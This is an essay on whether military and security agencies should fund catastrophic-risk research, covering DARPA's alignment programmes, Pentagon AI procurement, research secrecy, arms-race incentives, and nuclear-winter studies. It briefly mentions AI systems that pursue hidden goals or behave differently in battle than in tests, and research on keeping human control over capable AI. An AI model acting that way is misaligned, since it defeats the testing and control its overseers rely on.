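A defence department can act on a research finding by changing its own procedures, and a government can order companies to change theirs, while a foundation must rely on others to use what it publishes. Some people who work on AI risk care more about this power than about research money. They think policies that could slow dangerous AI development lack public legitimacy, and that the military could provide it. On this view, military involvement would be worthwhile even if the research it produced were worthless. Officials who took the danger seriously might also be more careful with the military's own AI projects.

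The plan depends on persuading very few people. The US military has more than a thousand headquarters with their own interests, but perhaps ten have the standing and resources to matter. The candidates include senior scientists at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, career officials in the Pentagon's policy office, and the staff who advise the head of Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces. Persuading any one of these groups might be enough.

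These are guesses about how a bureaucracy works, and the people making them also see how the plan could go wrong. A clumsy briefing could leave officials hostile to the subject for years. A persuaded agency might run an expensive programme that achieves nothing, with layers of managers between the researchers and their work. A subtler worry comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote on deterrence and bargaining. If foreign governments learn that American officials badly want to prevent an AI disaster, they can demand concessions in return for their help. That seems a weak reason to stay away, since people who fear such a disaster would be glad of China's help in preventing it, even if China demanded concessions.

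The military may also be the wrong user. Health agencies and DNA manufacturers would use much of the research on engineered pandemics, and AI companies would use most of the research on AI. In a letter that prefaces *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, promises that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, will reach government and military applications. Safer military systems would be worth having, but military systems account for a small part of what could go wrong with AI.

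The Pentagon is also a large customer of AI companies, and it could make safety a condition of purchase. Its GenAI.mil platform offers commercial models to more than 3 million soldiers, employees and contractors, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. So far, however, the Pentagon has used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions, in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Armed forces need AI that does as intended

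The argument from motive applies only to AI. A commander cannot rely on a system that pursues hidden goals or behaves differently in battle than in tests. These are two of the main problems that alignment researchers study, so an army that wants to use AI in combat has its own reason to pay for their work, whatever it thinks about human extinction. DARPA says that companies neglect many of the AI problems that matter most for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use.

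Armed forces already use AI in war and need research on its risks. In the war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and assemble plans of attack, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). CNAS expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, which take actions themselves, over the next few years. The Atlantic Council warns that jamming and cyberattacks may cut the links between such systems and their operators, and that the technology is advancing faster than the testing and training troops need before they can trust it.

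But an army that needs reliable AI may decide not to wait for it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and connects them better to its command systems. If commanders agree, they will accept some unreliability to avoid coming second. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that this is already happening, that the Pentagon is eager to use AI for every purpose as soon as possible, and that sensible controls may not follow.

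An army's motive for funding this research also covers only part of the problem. It wants its systems to follow its orders. Research that achieves this could help prevent a loss of human control, but it would not stop people from giving catastrophic orders.

### AICRAFT, a small trial

In early 2026 DARPA paid for AICRAFT, a project that tests the motive argument on a very small scale. It lends alignment researchers a team of engineers to try out ideas the researchers have no time to pursue. AE Studio, which runs the project, reasons that the best researchers spend their days running experiments or managing staff, while the United States has many more machine-learning engineers than alignment researchers.

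AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and run a two-week project for each. Each researcher would spend about four hours in total and receive a $1,000 stipend and at least 60 hours of engineering work. The company would recommend promising projects to DARPA for a three-month extension. Applicants had until 27 March to send a 500-word abstract on AI control, alignment or interpretability (the study of how a model produces its outputs), and the company interviewed promising applicants by phone. It judged the proposals itself, and particularly wanted risky ideas that no employer or other funder would support.

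The call for applications did not state the size of DARPA's award. The stipends total $6,000, and the promised engineering time is at least 360 hours, about nine weeks' work for one person. AE Studio nevertheless called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community. It hoped that success would justify public spending on a scale private donors cannot match.

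The terms promised each researcher a final report. One reader asked who would own the code and data, and what hurdles a researcher would face before publishing them. This matters because a new training method is hard to use without its code. AICRAFT counts as basic research (category 6.1), so DARPA's policy of leaving fundamental research free to publish may well cover it, but the policy would not determine who owns the code. Another reader asked who would decide whether to expand the programme, and whether that person cared about making today's language models more reliable or about controlling much more capable successors, since a project could look promising for one aim and pointless for the other.

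The two-week projects should have ended by the summer, but neither DARPA nor AE Studio appears to have published results. AICRAFT therefore shows that DARPA will pay for alignment work, but it does not yet show that the work was good.

The call also started an argument about whether alignment researchers should take the money at all. A critic who opposes war wrote that armed forces are the worst possible partners, because they build AI that is dangerous by design. The critic compared the call to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference, and wanted AI to have firm principles of its own, such as peace and respect for the law. A defender of the project made three replies:

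- The money is for basic science, in the same category as NSF grants, so the objection would condemn all basic research on alignment.
- The Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and without them the systems will be less safe.
- Asking for AI that values peace expresses a wish and gives engineers nothing to build.

The comparison with the NSF is too generous, because category 6.1 covers only fields related to national security. Companies do train models on written principles, though they cannot guarantee the outcome, so the remark about wishes is too hasty.

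The strongest reply is that the Pentagon will build AI anyway, but this is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's case for military money, which was that armed forces cannot field systems they do not trust. If AE Studio is right, unreliability is now holding military AI back, and alignment research would remove that obstacle, as the critic fears. If the Pentagon will field unreliable systems regardless, the research makes them less dangerous, but the Pentagon has less reason to pay for it than AE Studio claimed. Both may be partly true, perhaps of different weapons, but an advocate cannot rely fully on both.

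### What defence bodies pay for in late 2026

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA programme on AI interpretability, control and resistance to attack, in collaboration with the NSF and a Commerce Department centre that tests AI. AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF announced in June 2026, has the same partners and covers the same three subjects. DARPA describes it as "aligned with" the plan.

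DARPA drew up a research agenda of 15 problems with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence bodies. DARPA and these partners are openly steering research, and DARPA will revise the list every six months. Some of the problems concern present needs, such as models that keep working while an enemy attacks them. The part on control also includes groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which is close to what donors worried about catastrophic risk want to fund.

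It is harder to say whether the government has funded the programme properly. *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum* (Almeida, 2026) points out that DARPA announced it without a total budget. Marge told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped them at $1.5 million, plus computing costs, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's own site. The site lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. At the $1.5 million cap, 50 projects would cost $75 million, or about 4 percent of what private funders expect to give for AI safety this year.

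Each university enters one proposal per round, its team presents it at a "pitch day", and a governing council picks the winners. The sponsors include DTRA, the armed services and the intelligence agencies' research arm. Winners receive a subcontract rather than a grant and must demonstrate their results to the council. They are expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence so other researchers can use it. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch. These rules are stricter than DARPA's general policy, which sets no citizenship requirements for fundamental research.

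DARPA also runs CLARA, a programme for AI that combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can follow and check its reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes the programme's technical aims, and Granted AI (2026) gives its terms. The table compares the three programmes.

| Programme | What it pays for | Size of one project | Length | What the researchers produce |
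|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICRAFT | Engineers to test alignment ideas | At least 60 hours of engineering and a $1,000 stipend | Two weeks | A report |
| CLARA | AI whose reasoning people can check | Up to $2 million | Two years | Open-source software |
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control, resistance to attack | Up to $1.5 million in the first round, plus computing | One year | Open-source work and a demonstration |

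Most of the Pentagon's AI work is not research of this kind, and some of it is testing. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that both armed services committees, in their versions of the 2026 defence authorisation act, told the department to set up teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models. Such a team can keep a bad model out of service without discovering anything that would make the next model safer.

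Much of the rest is procurement. In November the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Soldier Systems, 2026) says the office exists to put AI tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale". A large defence budget for AI is therefore poor evidence of a large budget for AI safety.

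Security officials have also gained a role in overseeing AI companies. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate policy and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

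At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. An intelligence chief leads the Force, but a civilian body, the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, will produce the report. David Sacks will lead the study, and Michael will work out how AI companies should warn the government of breaches and hacks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

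iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee to oversee the teams should meet by 31 January 2027. None of these oversight measures pays for research. If the science council recommends a research programme, Congress or an existing agency will still have to fund it.

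## The case against defence and security budgets

Critics expect that if Congress funded this research through the Pentagon, the military would choose questions that suit its own needs, keep some of the results secret and treat a danger to everyone as a contest with rival states. Programmes meant to protect people might also create new dangers, and a new defence secretary could cancel the programmes within weeks.

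### Who chooses the questions

Funders can steer a researcher's whole career towards questions that mainly interest them, even if the researcher reports every result honestly. Widder and colleagues looked for this steering in US defence grant calls. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the federal grants website, selected the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format. They built a searchable database, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programmes from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They then read selected calls closely, including three long-running series that the Pentagon classes as basic research.

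One of these series offers fellowships to individual professors. In the 2024 call, officials invited "blue sky" research but also wanted it to lead to new military capabilities and train students for the defence workforce. In 2016 the call's neuroscience section included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries, but in later years the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems.

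Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method's past success, name an obstacle to using it in the field, and ask for research to remove the obstacle. In a 2021 call, for example, officials praised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. This pattern lets officials present earlier spending as a success and still justify more.

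The pattern may not be unique to the military. Almost every grant call in any science describes something that works but not well enough, and the study did not compare defence calls with those of a civil science agency. AI safety researchers would also choose to work on some of these obstacles. In 2018 defence officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, and in 2021 they noted that it gives few guarantees about a system's behaviour. A researcher who wants to prevent a loss of control over AI could answer such a call without changing their plans much.

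The calls also don't show which proposals won, or what the winners would have studied without the money. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that records of the awards would deepen their analysis. They describe the Pentagon and researchers as influencing each other. New AI techniques appeared in the calls soon after becoming popular among academics, so the Pentagon was partly following researchers' interests.

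Military funding can allow researchers a lot of freedom, as it has in pure mathematics. *The Responsibility of the Scientist Today* (Master, 2021) started an online discussion of military funding among category theorists, who study abstract mathematical structures and the relations between them. One of them, John Baez, pointed out that Saunders Mac Lane, a founder of the subject, had thanked the US Air Force in a 1963 textbook for many years of support. In 2014 the Air Force gave $7.5 million over five years to a team working on homotopy type theory, a proposed new foundation for mathematics. Neither subject is obviously connected with weapons, though by 2017 the Army was describing homotopy type theory as of significant interest for military applications.

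Baez had a worse experience with DARPA. He joined a programme on the design of complex systems, produced some results he liked and used the money to support two younger researchers. Nobody told him what to conclude, but he quit because the programme left no time for the ideas he found most interesting and because its military purposes had become clearer. Mac Lane had support for "various subjects" over many years, while Baez was a subcontractor on a project with a fixed goal, which suggests that the type of programme matters.

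The law has also changed since Mac Lane's textbook. According to *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* (Evans, 2025), the Mansfield Amendments of 1969 and 1973 required basic research funded by the Pentagon to have a direct or apparent relation to a military function. The 2014 grant shows that very abstract work could still qualify. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) makes a similar point about AI, noting that much federal AI funding, most of it from defence and intelligence agencies, went to methods and training that nearly any industry could use, though the same agencies also funded surveillance and automated military decisions.

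In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes found both large gains and large gaps in American oceanography during the Cold War, when the US Navy was its main funder. The Navy wanted to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid scientists to study the currents, temperatures and sea-floor features that affect how sound travels under water. This work greatly improved knowledge of how the deep ocean circulates and contributed to the theory of plate tectonics. In 1977, scientists diving in *Alvin*, a submersible built with Navy money, found animals living around hot springs on the floor of the Pacific.

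But oceanographers came to treat the sea mainly as a medium for sound and submarines, and learned much less about it as a habitat. In the 1990s a group of them proposed to measure global warming by sending loud, low-frequency sounds across whole oceans. Biologists and the public feared the sounds would harm whales. Despite decades of research on underwater sound, the oceanographers knew too little about its effects on animals to reassure them.

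Oreskes's history suggests that defence-funded research on catastrophic risk may have gaps on topics where the military has no use for the answer or might not welcome it. Examples are natural pandemics, false alarms in a country's own warning systems, and nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. The history cannot show what would have happened under another funder, however, and without the Navy there might have been less oceanography of every kind, including marine biology.

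Such gaps do more damage when one or a few funders supply most of a field's money. The Navy dominated oceanography funding, so few others could pay for what it ignored. Evans puts the Pentagon's share of US government funding for AI at more than 80 percent. But private donors now give enough to AI safety to fund much of what the Pentagon neglects.

### Fewer people to find the mistakes

Classification limits information to people who have a security clearance and need it for their work. Under publication review, which is milder, the researcher sends a manuscript to the funder, who may ask for cuts or a delay. Both reduce the number of people who can check a result.

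Classification makes errors in research harder to catch because fewer people can read it. Suppose each specialist who reads a risk estimate has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing a serious error in it. Ten specialists with clearances will catch the error about 40 percent of the time, while a hundred specialists reading it in a journal will catch it more than 99 percent of the time. Classification also limits public criticism, because only people with clearances can see the evidence, and they cannot publish objections that draw on it.

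The US Navy, for example, classified detailed measurements of ocean depth because they were useful in submarine warfare. Oreskes argues that this secrecy held back the geologist Harry Hess and others trying to work out how the ocean floor forms. Hess served in the naval reserve and had better access than most, but other geologists could not test his ideas against the classified data.

Secrecy can also disrupt work that officials have already cleared. Jason Lyall, a political scientist with a Pentagon grant, studied the effects of American airstrikes in Afghanistan using declassified military records. In 2010, when WikiLeaks published secret documents about the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Pentagon barred its grantees from using them and froze Lyall's access to declassified data for nearly a year. It lifted the freeze only after the Air Force office that paid for his research intervened.

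Lyall's case also supports the other side. Without the military he would have had no such data, and he was able to present the unwelcome finding that insurgents attacked more often and killed more people in places that American aircraft had bombed. Universities can also protect themselves to some extent. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research money from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues, but by default it accepts such money only if its researchers are free to publish. It allows restricted work in semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in academic departments.

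Some results should stay secret whoever pays for them. A method for making a virus more contagious or a list of unpatched flaws in the software that runs a power grid could help an attacker. But it is hard to limit secrecy to such results. *Trump Announces New "AI Force"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI hardware company, wants all work on AI for biodefence or cyberdefence to take place under government contract and "strict clearance/export control". A rule that broad could cover AI software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, even though manufacturers in many countries would have to use that software and outside biologists are well placed to find its flaws.

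### A shared danger and a national budget

Any national programme has a reason to undercount harm to foreigners. Americans are less than 5 percent of humanity, so a US agency that counts only American deaths would ignore more than 95 percent of the deaths in a catastrophe that strikes all countries equally. A defence ministry also has a reason to accept danger, because its job is to be stronger than an adversary.

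A simple model shows how this can make everyone worse off. Two equally powerful countries each decide whether to field an AI system before testing it properly. If only one does, it gains an advantage worth $100 billion and the other loses the same amount. If both do, the advantages cancel out. Each early system also adds a small risk of global catastrophe, which costs each country $50 billion in expectation. The table gives the results for one country, in billions of dollars.

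| | Rival waits | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −150 |
| Country fields early | +50 | −100 |

The country is $50 billion better off fielding its system early, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both field early and each loses $100 billion, though neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

Safety research can reduce these losses or increase them. If it halves the risk, both countries still field their systems early, but each loses $50 billion instead of $100 billion. Now suppose that each early system would do $120 billion in expected harm to each country. Fielding one early would be a mistake even if the rival waited, so both countries would wait and lose nothing. If research halved the expected harm to $60 billion per system, going early would become worthwhile. Both countries would do so, and each would lose $120 billion from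 the two systems combined.

The effect of military alignment research therefore depends on whether AI's unreliability is now holding armed forces back. That question was also unsettled in the argument over AICRAFT, DARPA's small alignment project. But changing the funder doesn't solve this problem if the results are public, since an army can read a paper that a civil agency paid for. The funder matters more when someone has to decide whether to wait, because an official whose task is to win the $100 billion advantage is a poor choice to make that decision.

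Officials in Washington do appear to think in terms of a race. In November the head of the Pentagon's newly renamed AI office gave its purpose as "decisive military superiority", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). That is a reasonable aim for an office that supplies tools to soldiers, but it gives the office little reason to fund research that might support delay.

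The possibility of military control over AI became a subject of public debate on 19 September, when President Trump announced that he would form an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. The Business Times' *Trump proposes 'AI Force' amid rogue-agent fears but rejects new regulations* reported that he did not make clear whether it would be a military command or a civilian agency. Zee News' *We can't lose to China* reported that he promised not to hinder the industry and planned to use existing criminal and civil law against wrongdoing.

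Supporters saw the force as a way to increase expertise and speed. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, expected it to strengthen knowledge of AI in the Pentagon and the rest of the government. Rich McCormick, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, argued that China was moving fast and America had to move faster. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, praised him for refusing to pause AI development, arguing that a pause would hand the lead to China. In the model's terms, Sacks assumes that the rival will field its system early whatever the United States does, and if he is right, waiting alone is the worst choice.

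Opponents wanted civilians in charge. An unnamed industry representative complained that the government would use the Pentagon to dominate AI even though civilian agencies could regulate it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that AI affects so many agencies that someone in the White House should coordinate them. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that Congress had given the Space Force a doctrine, a budget and a personnel system, and that nothing equivalent existed for AI. But he thought the idea belonged more naturally with the Defense Department. Klippenstein, a journalist who doubts that AI threatens human survival, expected the public to lose its say over AI once it became a national security matter.

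The outcome so far seems to be a compromise. An intelligence chief leads the Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up two weeks later, but it is a coordinating body without statutory authority. The Pentagon is separately planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Congress may not support. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that on 3 December the Pentagon set a timetable for establishing the command by next October.

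None of this proves that defence money for safety research would speed up an arms race. The Pentagon even paid to make a former adversary's weapons safer, through the Nunn-Lugar programme, because a stolen Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. But that programme began as the Soviet Union was collapsing, when helping Russia carried little military risk. Helping China make its military AI more reliable would be much harder to defend in Congress.

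### A customer that would not accept limits

The Pentagon may exclude a supplier that wants to restrict how the military uses AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow unrestricted use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then left the company out of its AI deals, Military Times reported in June. The federal government also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might endanger government systems, and the company sued.

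The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting AI companies restrict how the military uses their tools. In a democracy, elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces may fight, not a company's unelected managers. Commanders also need to know that a tool will be available in a crisis, and they could not plan around their equipment if every supplier could forbid particular missions.

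The argument for Anthropic's position is that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets without human control, and that existing law was not written for surveillance by machines that can read vast amounts of data at once. A company that knows its product's weaknesses has good reason to refuse a use it considers dangerous, and the customer can buy from someone else. The Pentagon and Anthropic did agree on some things. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, praised Anthropic and its rivals for agreeing to let the government examine powerful models before release.

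This dispute was over a product purchase, so it is only indirect evidence about research grants. There is no sign that DARPA has punished a grantee for objecting to a military use. But a grantee would have less bargaining power than Anthropic, which has many other customers. A university group that gets most of its money from the Pentagon could lose its staff if it refused a request. The group also cannot control who uses its methods once it has published them.

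Lyall received such a request. After he presented his findings on airstrikes, some members of his audience noticed that the insurgents' responses were predictable in place and time. Although his research had suggested that bombing was counterproductive, they asked him to run his analysis in near-real time so that the Air Force could use it for targeting. They offered him more recent data in return, but he declined.

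### Protection that creates danger

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there who worked on anthrax vaccines, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

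Investigators believed that Ivins feared for the future of the vaccine programme he had spent his career on, and that he carried out the attack to revive it. If they were right, a programme meant to protect soldiers gave him the material, the skill and the motive for the attack. The attack also contributed to the rapid growth in biodefence spending in the following years.

At the FBI's request, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence and reported in 2011. The FBI had tested more than 1,000 samples of the same anthrax strain for four genetic variants found in the letters. Its case relied on only a few samples having all four, and on these appearing to come from the flask. The reviewers found the results consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but judged that the science alone could not establish their origin. The same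 variants might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not examined rigorously enough. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone, and that its case also included Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his behaviour during the investigation.

The review did not overturn the FBI's conclusion but left it uncertain, so the letters are good evidence that a biodefence programme could cause an attack and weaker evidence that this one did. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the same crime with a contagious engineered virus could have killed far more people.

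The number of people with access to dangerous pathogens therefore matters. If 10,000 people can handle a dangerous virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of deliberately releasing it each year, the chance of an attack from inside is about 1 percent a year. To be worthwhile, the programme has to reduce the danger from outside by more than it adds from inside. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the danger from inside grows with the number of staff, so a small programme can be safer than a large one that employs equally trustworthy people.

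Work on AI is also dual-use, meaning its results can serve both protection and attack. The Business Times reports that US Cyber Command is testing advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find weaknesses in adversaries' networks that it could attack. The command also uses them to find and repair flaws in American infrastructure. The two tasks need much the same skill, so a programme that measures how well a model can break into computers may also teach an agency how to improve that ability.

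### The end of Minerva

The Pentagon can also lose interest in research it funds. Its Minerva Research Initiative, begun in 2008, paid university social scientists to study matters such as terrorism, political unrest and the effects of new technology. It usually spent $15 million to $20 million a year, a lot for social science but very little for the Pentagon. The first Trump administration proposed ending it in 2020 (Redden, *Pentagon Proposes Cuts to Social Science Research*, 2020). Some critics objected to the Pentagon's influence over the research questions, while others thought the programme had never quite produced the results expected of it, according to WGBH's *As the war on terror winds down the Pentagon cuts social science* (2020). A National Academies review that year was more favourable. Evans, who held Minerva funding, writes that the reviewers found the research high-quality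 and useful to the department, but wanted its results to reach officials more effectively.

Minerva survived for another five years. The Department of Defense was still inviting proposals for it in early 2025, with full applications due on 28 February. On 7 March, the department cancelled 91 social science studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year, according to NTD's *Pentagon Discontinues 91 Studies Related to Climate Change, Other Topics* (2025). That saving is about one seven-thousandth of the $210 billion defence research and development budget for fiscal 2026.

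In its announcement of the cuts, reprinted in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025), the Pentagon said that research must meet pressing needs for advanced military capabilities. The cancelled projects included studies of food, climate and instability in Africa, and of conspiracy theories used as weapons. Research on how societies withstand food shortages is also relevant to global catastrophes, but it is hard to present as a military capability. Evans lost three defence-funded projects, including an Army-funded study of how predictions about the future of AI, from utopian to catastrophic, influence defence policy.

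The Pentagon still funds university science. In October 2026 it announced a consortium for "problem-based basic research", in which university teams will work on pressing scientific challenges, according to a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release also lists $40 million for AI Forge, enough for about 26 projects of the first round's maximum size, before computing costs. But a researcher who needs ten years to build up a field has to consider that the next secretary may have different priorities, as the Minerva researchers discovered.

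### What civil agencies share with the Pentagon

Unreliability is an argument against depending on any federal funder. The National Science Foundation also ended grants midway in April 2025, mainly those on diversity and misinformation (Miller and Zimmer, 2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for work on AI literacy more than a year early and received no official explanation. The National Institutes of Health cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). But the military was the steadier funder in one important case, continuing research on mRNA vaccines after the health department had dropped its own, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Military Is Picking Up mRNA Vaccine Research*.

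Civil agencies have also paid for dangerous biology. In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A government advisory board first asked journals to withhold the details and later agreed to publication, so civil funders sometimes have to consider secrecy too. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have accidentally exposed dozens of its own workers to live anthrax. Such work needs strict limits on who does it and how, whichever department pays.

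Every national agency tends to undercount harm to foreigners, though less so if it does not have to beat a rival. An international fund, or a donor who cares equally about people everywhere, would avoid more of this problem than moving the funding from the Pentagon to the National Science Foundation would.

The objections that apply only to defence money concern the military's purpose. The Pentagon's basic research must, by definition, relate to national security, while a civil agency can fund a study of natural pandemics or of the harm done by its own country's weapons without such a link. Security clearances and classified results are routine in defence work but unusual in civil science. Defence agencies also judge technology partly by the advantage it gives over an adversary, and they employ people who can turn a protective finding into a weapon. These objections are strongest for research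 on AI that the military wants to use and for research that might embarrass it, and weak for a grant for open mathematics.

Some researchers object to military money on principle, whatever its terms. Master's discussion began with an essay by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who held that scientists who accept army contracts, or even organise meetings partly funded by the military, give up their responsibility to humanity. John van de Wetering, a European researcher, replied that it was unfair to put the burden on scientists competing for scarce jobs, and that voters should move the money from the military to universities. He added that if scrupulous people refuse the money, less scrupulous people will get it. This last argument is a weak reason to join a harmful project, because it would excuse almost anything. It is stronger for research that is useful in itself, where a careful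 researcher may do the work more safely than whoever would replace them.

Researchers who want to avoid the military may find that harder in future. The October release announced that the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation had agreed to plan research together, with AI Forge among the first subjects. An AI researcher who turns to the civil agency may find that defence officials helped choose the questions.

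## Nuclear war: one risk studied with both kinds of money

The Pentagon, civil science agencies and private donors have all paid scientists to study nuclear winter since the early 1980s, so it is the closest thing catastrophic-risk research has to a comparison between kinds of funding. If military funders avoid questions whose answers they may not like, this research should have suffered, because its findings affect how useful nuclear weapons are.

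Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war. Bombs set cities on fire, and the fires send up black soot. If the soot stays low, rain washes it out within days or weeks. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay there for years, spread around the world and absorb sunlight before it reaches the ground. The land then cools, rainfall decreases and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. How bad this gets depends on how much there is to burn, how fiercely it burns and how high the soot rises.

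### Defence money in the 1980s

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested, in a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, that smoke from a nuclear war could darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks. The following year Richard Turco and four colleagues calculated the cooling and named it nuclear winter. Turco worked for a company called R&D Associates, the astronomer Carl Sagan was at Cornell University, and the other three worked for NASA, a civil agency. In the team's main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a research review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Critics pointed out that the very simple model averaged over the whole globe, had no seasons, and treated the planet as either all land or all ocean.

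The Pentagon was already paying for an independent assessment, which it had commissioned from the National Academy of Sciences in early 1983. The Academy reported in December 1984 that nuclear winter was plausible but that nobody could yet give reliable figures. GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the government programme that followed, which had $5.5 million in fiscal year 1986. The Defense Department, which deploys nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department, which builds them and runs the weapons laboratories, gave $2.5 million each, together about nine-tenths of the money. The National Science Foundation gave the other $0.5 million.

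Those departments got a worrying answer from Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, which concluded in 1983 that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The archive, whose account Portside reprinted, adds that the laboratory stressed the uncertainties but found its results in "qualitative accord" with those of Turco's team. Edward Teller, who had founded the laboratory, wanted to refute or weaken Turco's findings.

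Scouras and colleagues name the funders of seven Cold War studies that they also group by severity. The table combines the two lists.

| Funder | Studies close to the early, severe predictions | Studies with milder cooling |
|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department | 2 | 1 |
| Defense Nuclear Agency (Pentagon) | 1 | 0 |
| National Science Foundation | 1 | 1 |
| Australian government | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four studies with Pentagon or Energy Department money supported the severe predictions, compared with one of the other three. Seven studies are too few to show that military money favoured alarming results, but they count against the idea that it suppressed them.

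The funders had more influence over which questions were studied. Scientists who drafted the programme had offered the White House options of up to $14 million for 1986. Some scientists also wanted research on the biological effects to start at once, but officials in the White House science office considered these effects secondary. The 1986 programme left them out, so the government paid for research on how cold it would get but not on how many people would starve.

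The White House office also complained that GAO had made the theory look more valid than it was by discussing what it might mean for policy, and it objected to GAO publishing the larger funding options. GAO kept both the policy discussion and the funding options in its report.

There is little sign that the military acted on what it learned about nuclear winter, although its ability to act on research is a common argument for defence money. Congress ordered the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to review the research and what it meant for policy. Weinberger replied in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985) that the findings only strengthened the existing policy of preventing nuclear war. The same year, a study for the Pentagon reported that American planners did not consider how much smoke a target would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns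 Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Scouras and colleagues could not establish that nuclear winter changed either superpower's strategy, although some of the scientists involved believe it helped bring about later cuts in the arsenals.

### How donors came to pay

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War, and Scouras and colleagues found no comprehensive study of nuclear winter between 1994 and 2006. Nobody had disproved the theory, and the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads. Government interest had probably depended on how likely a war seemed.

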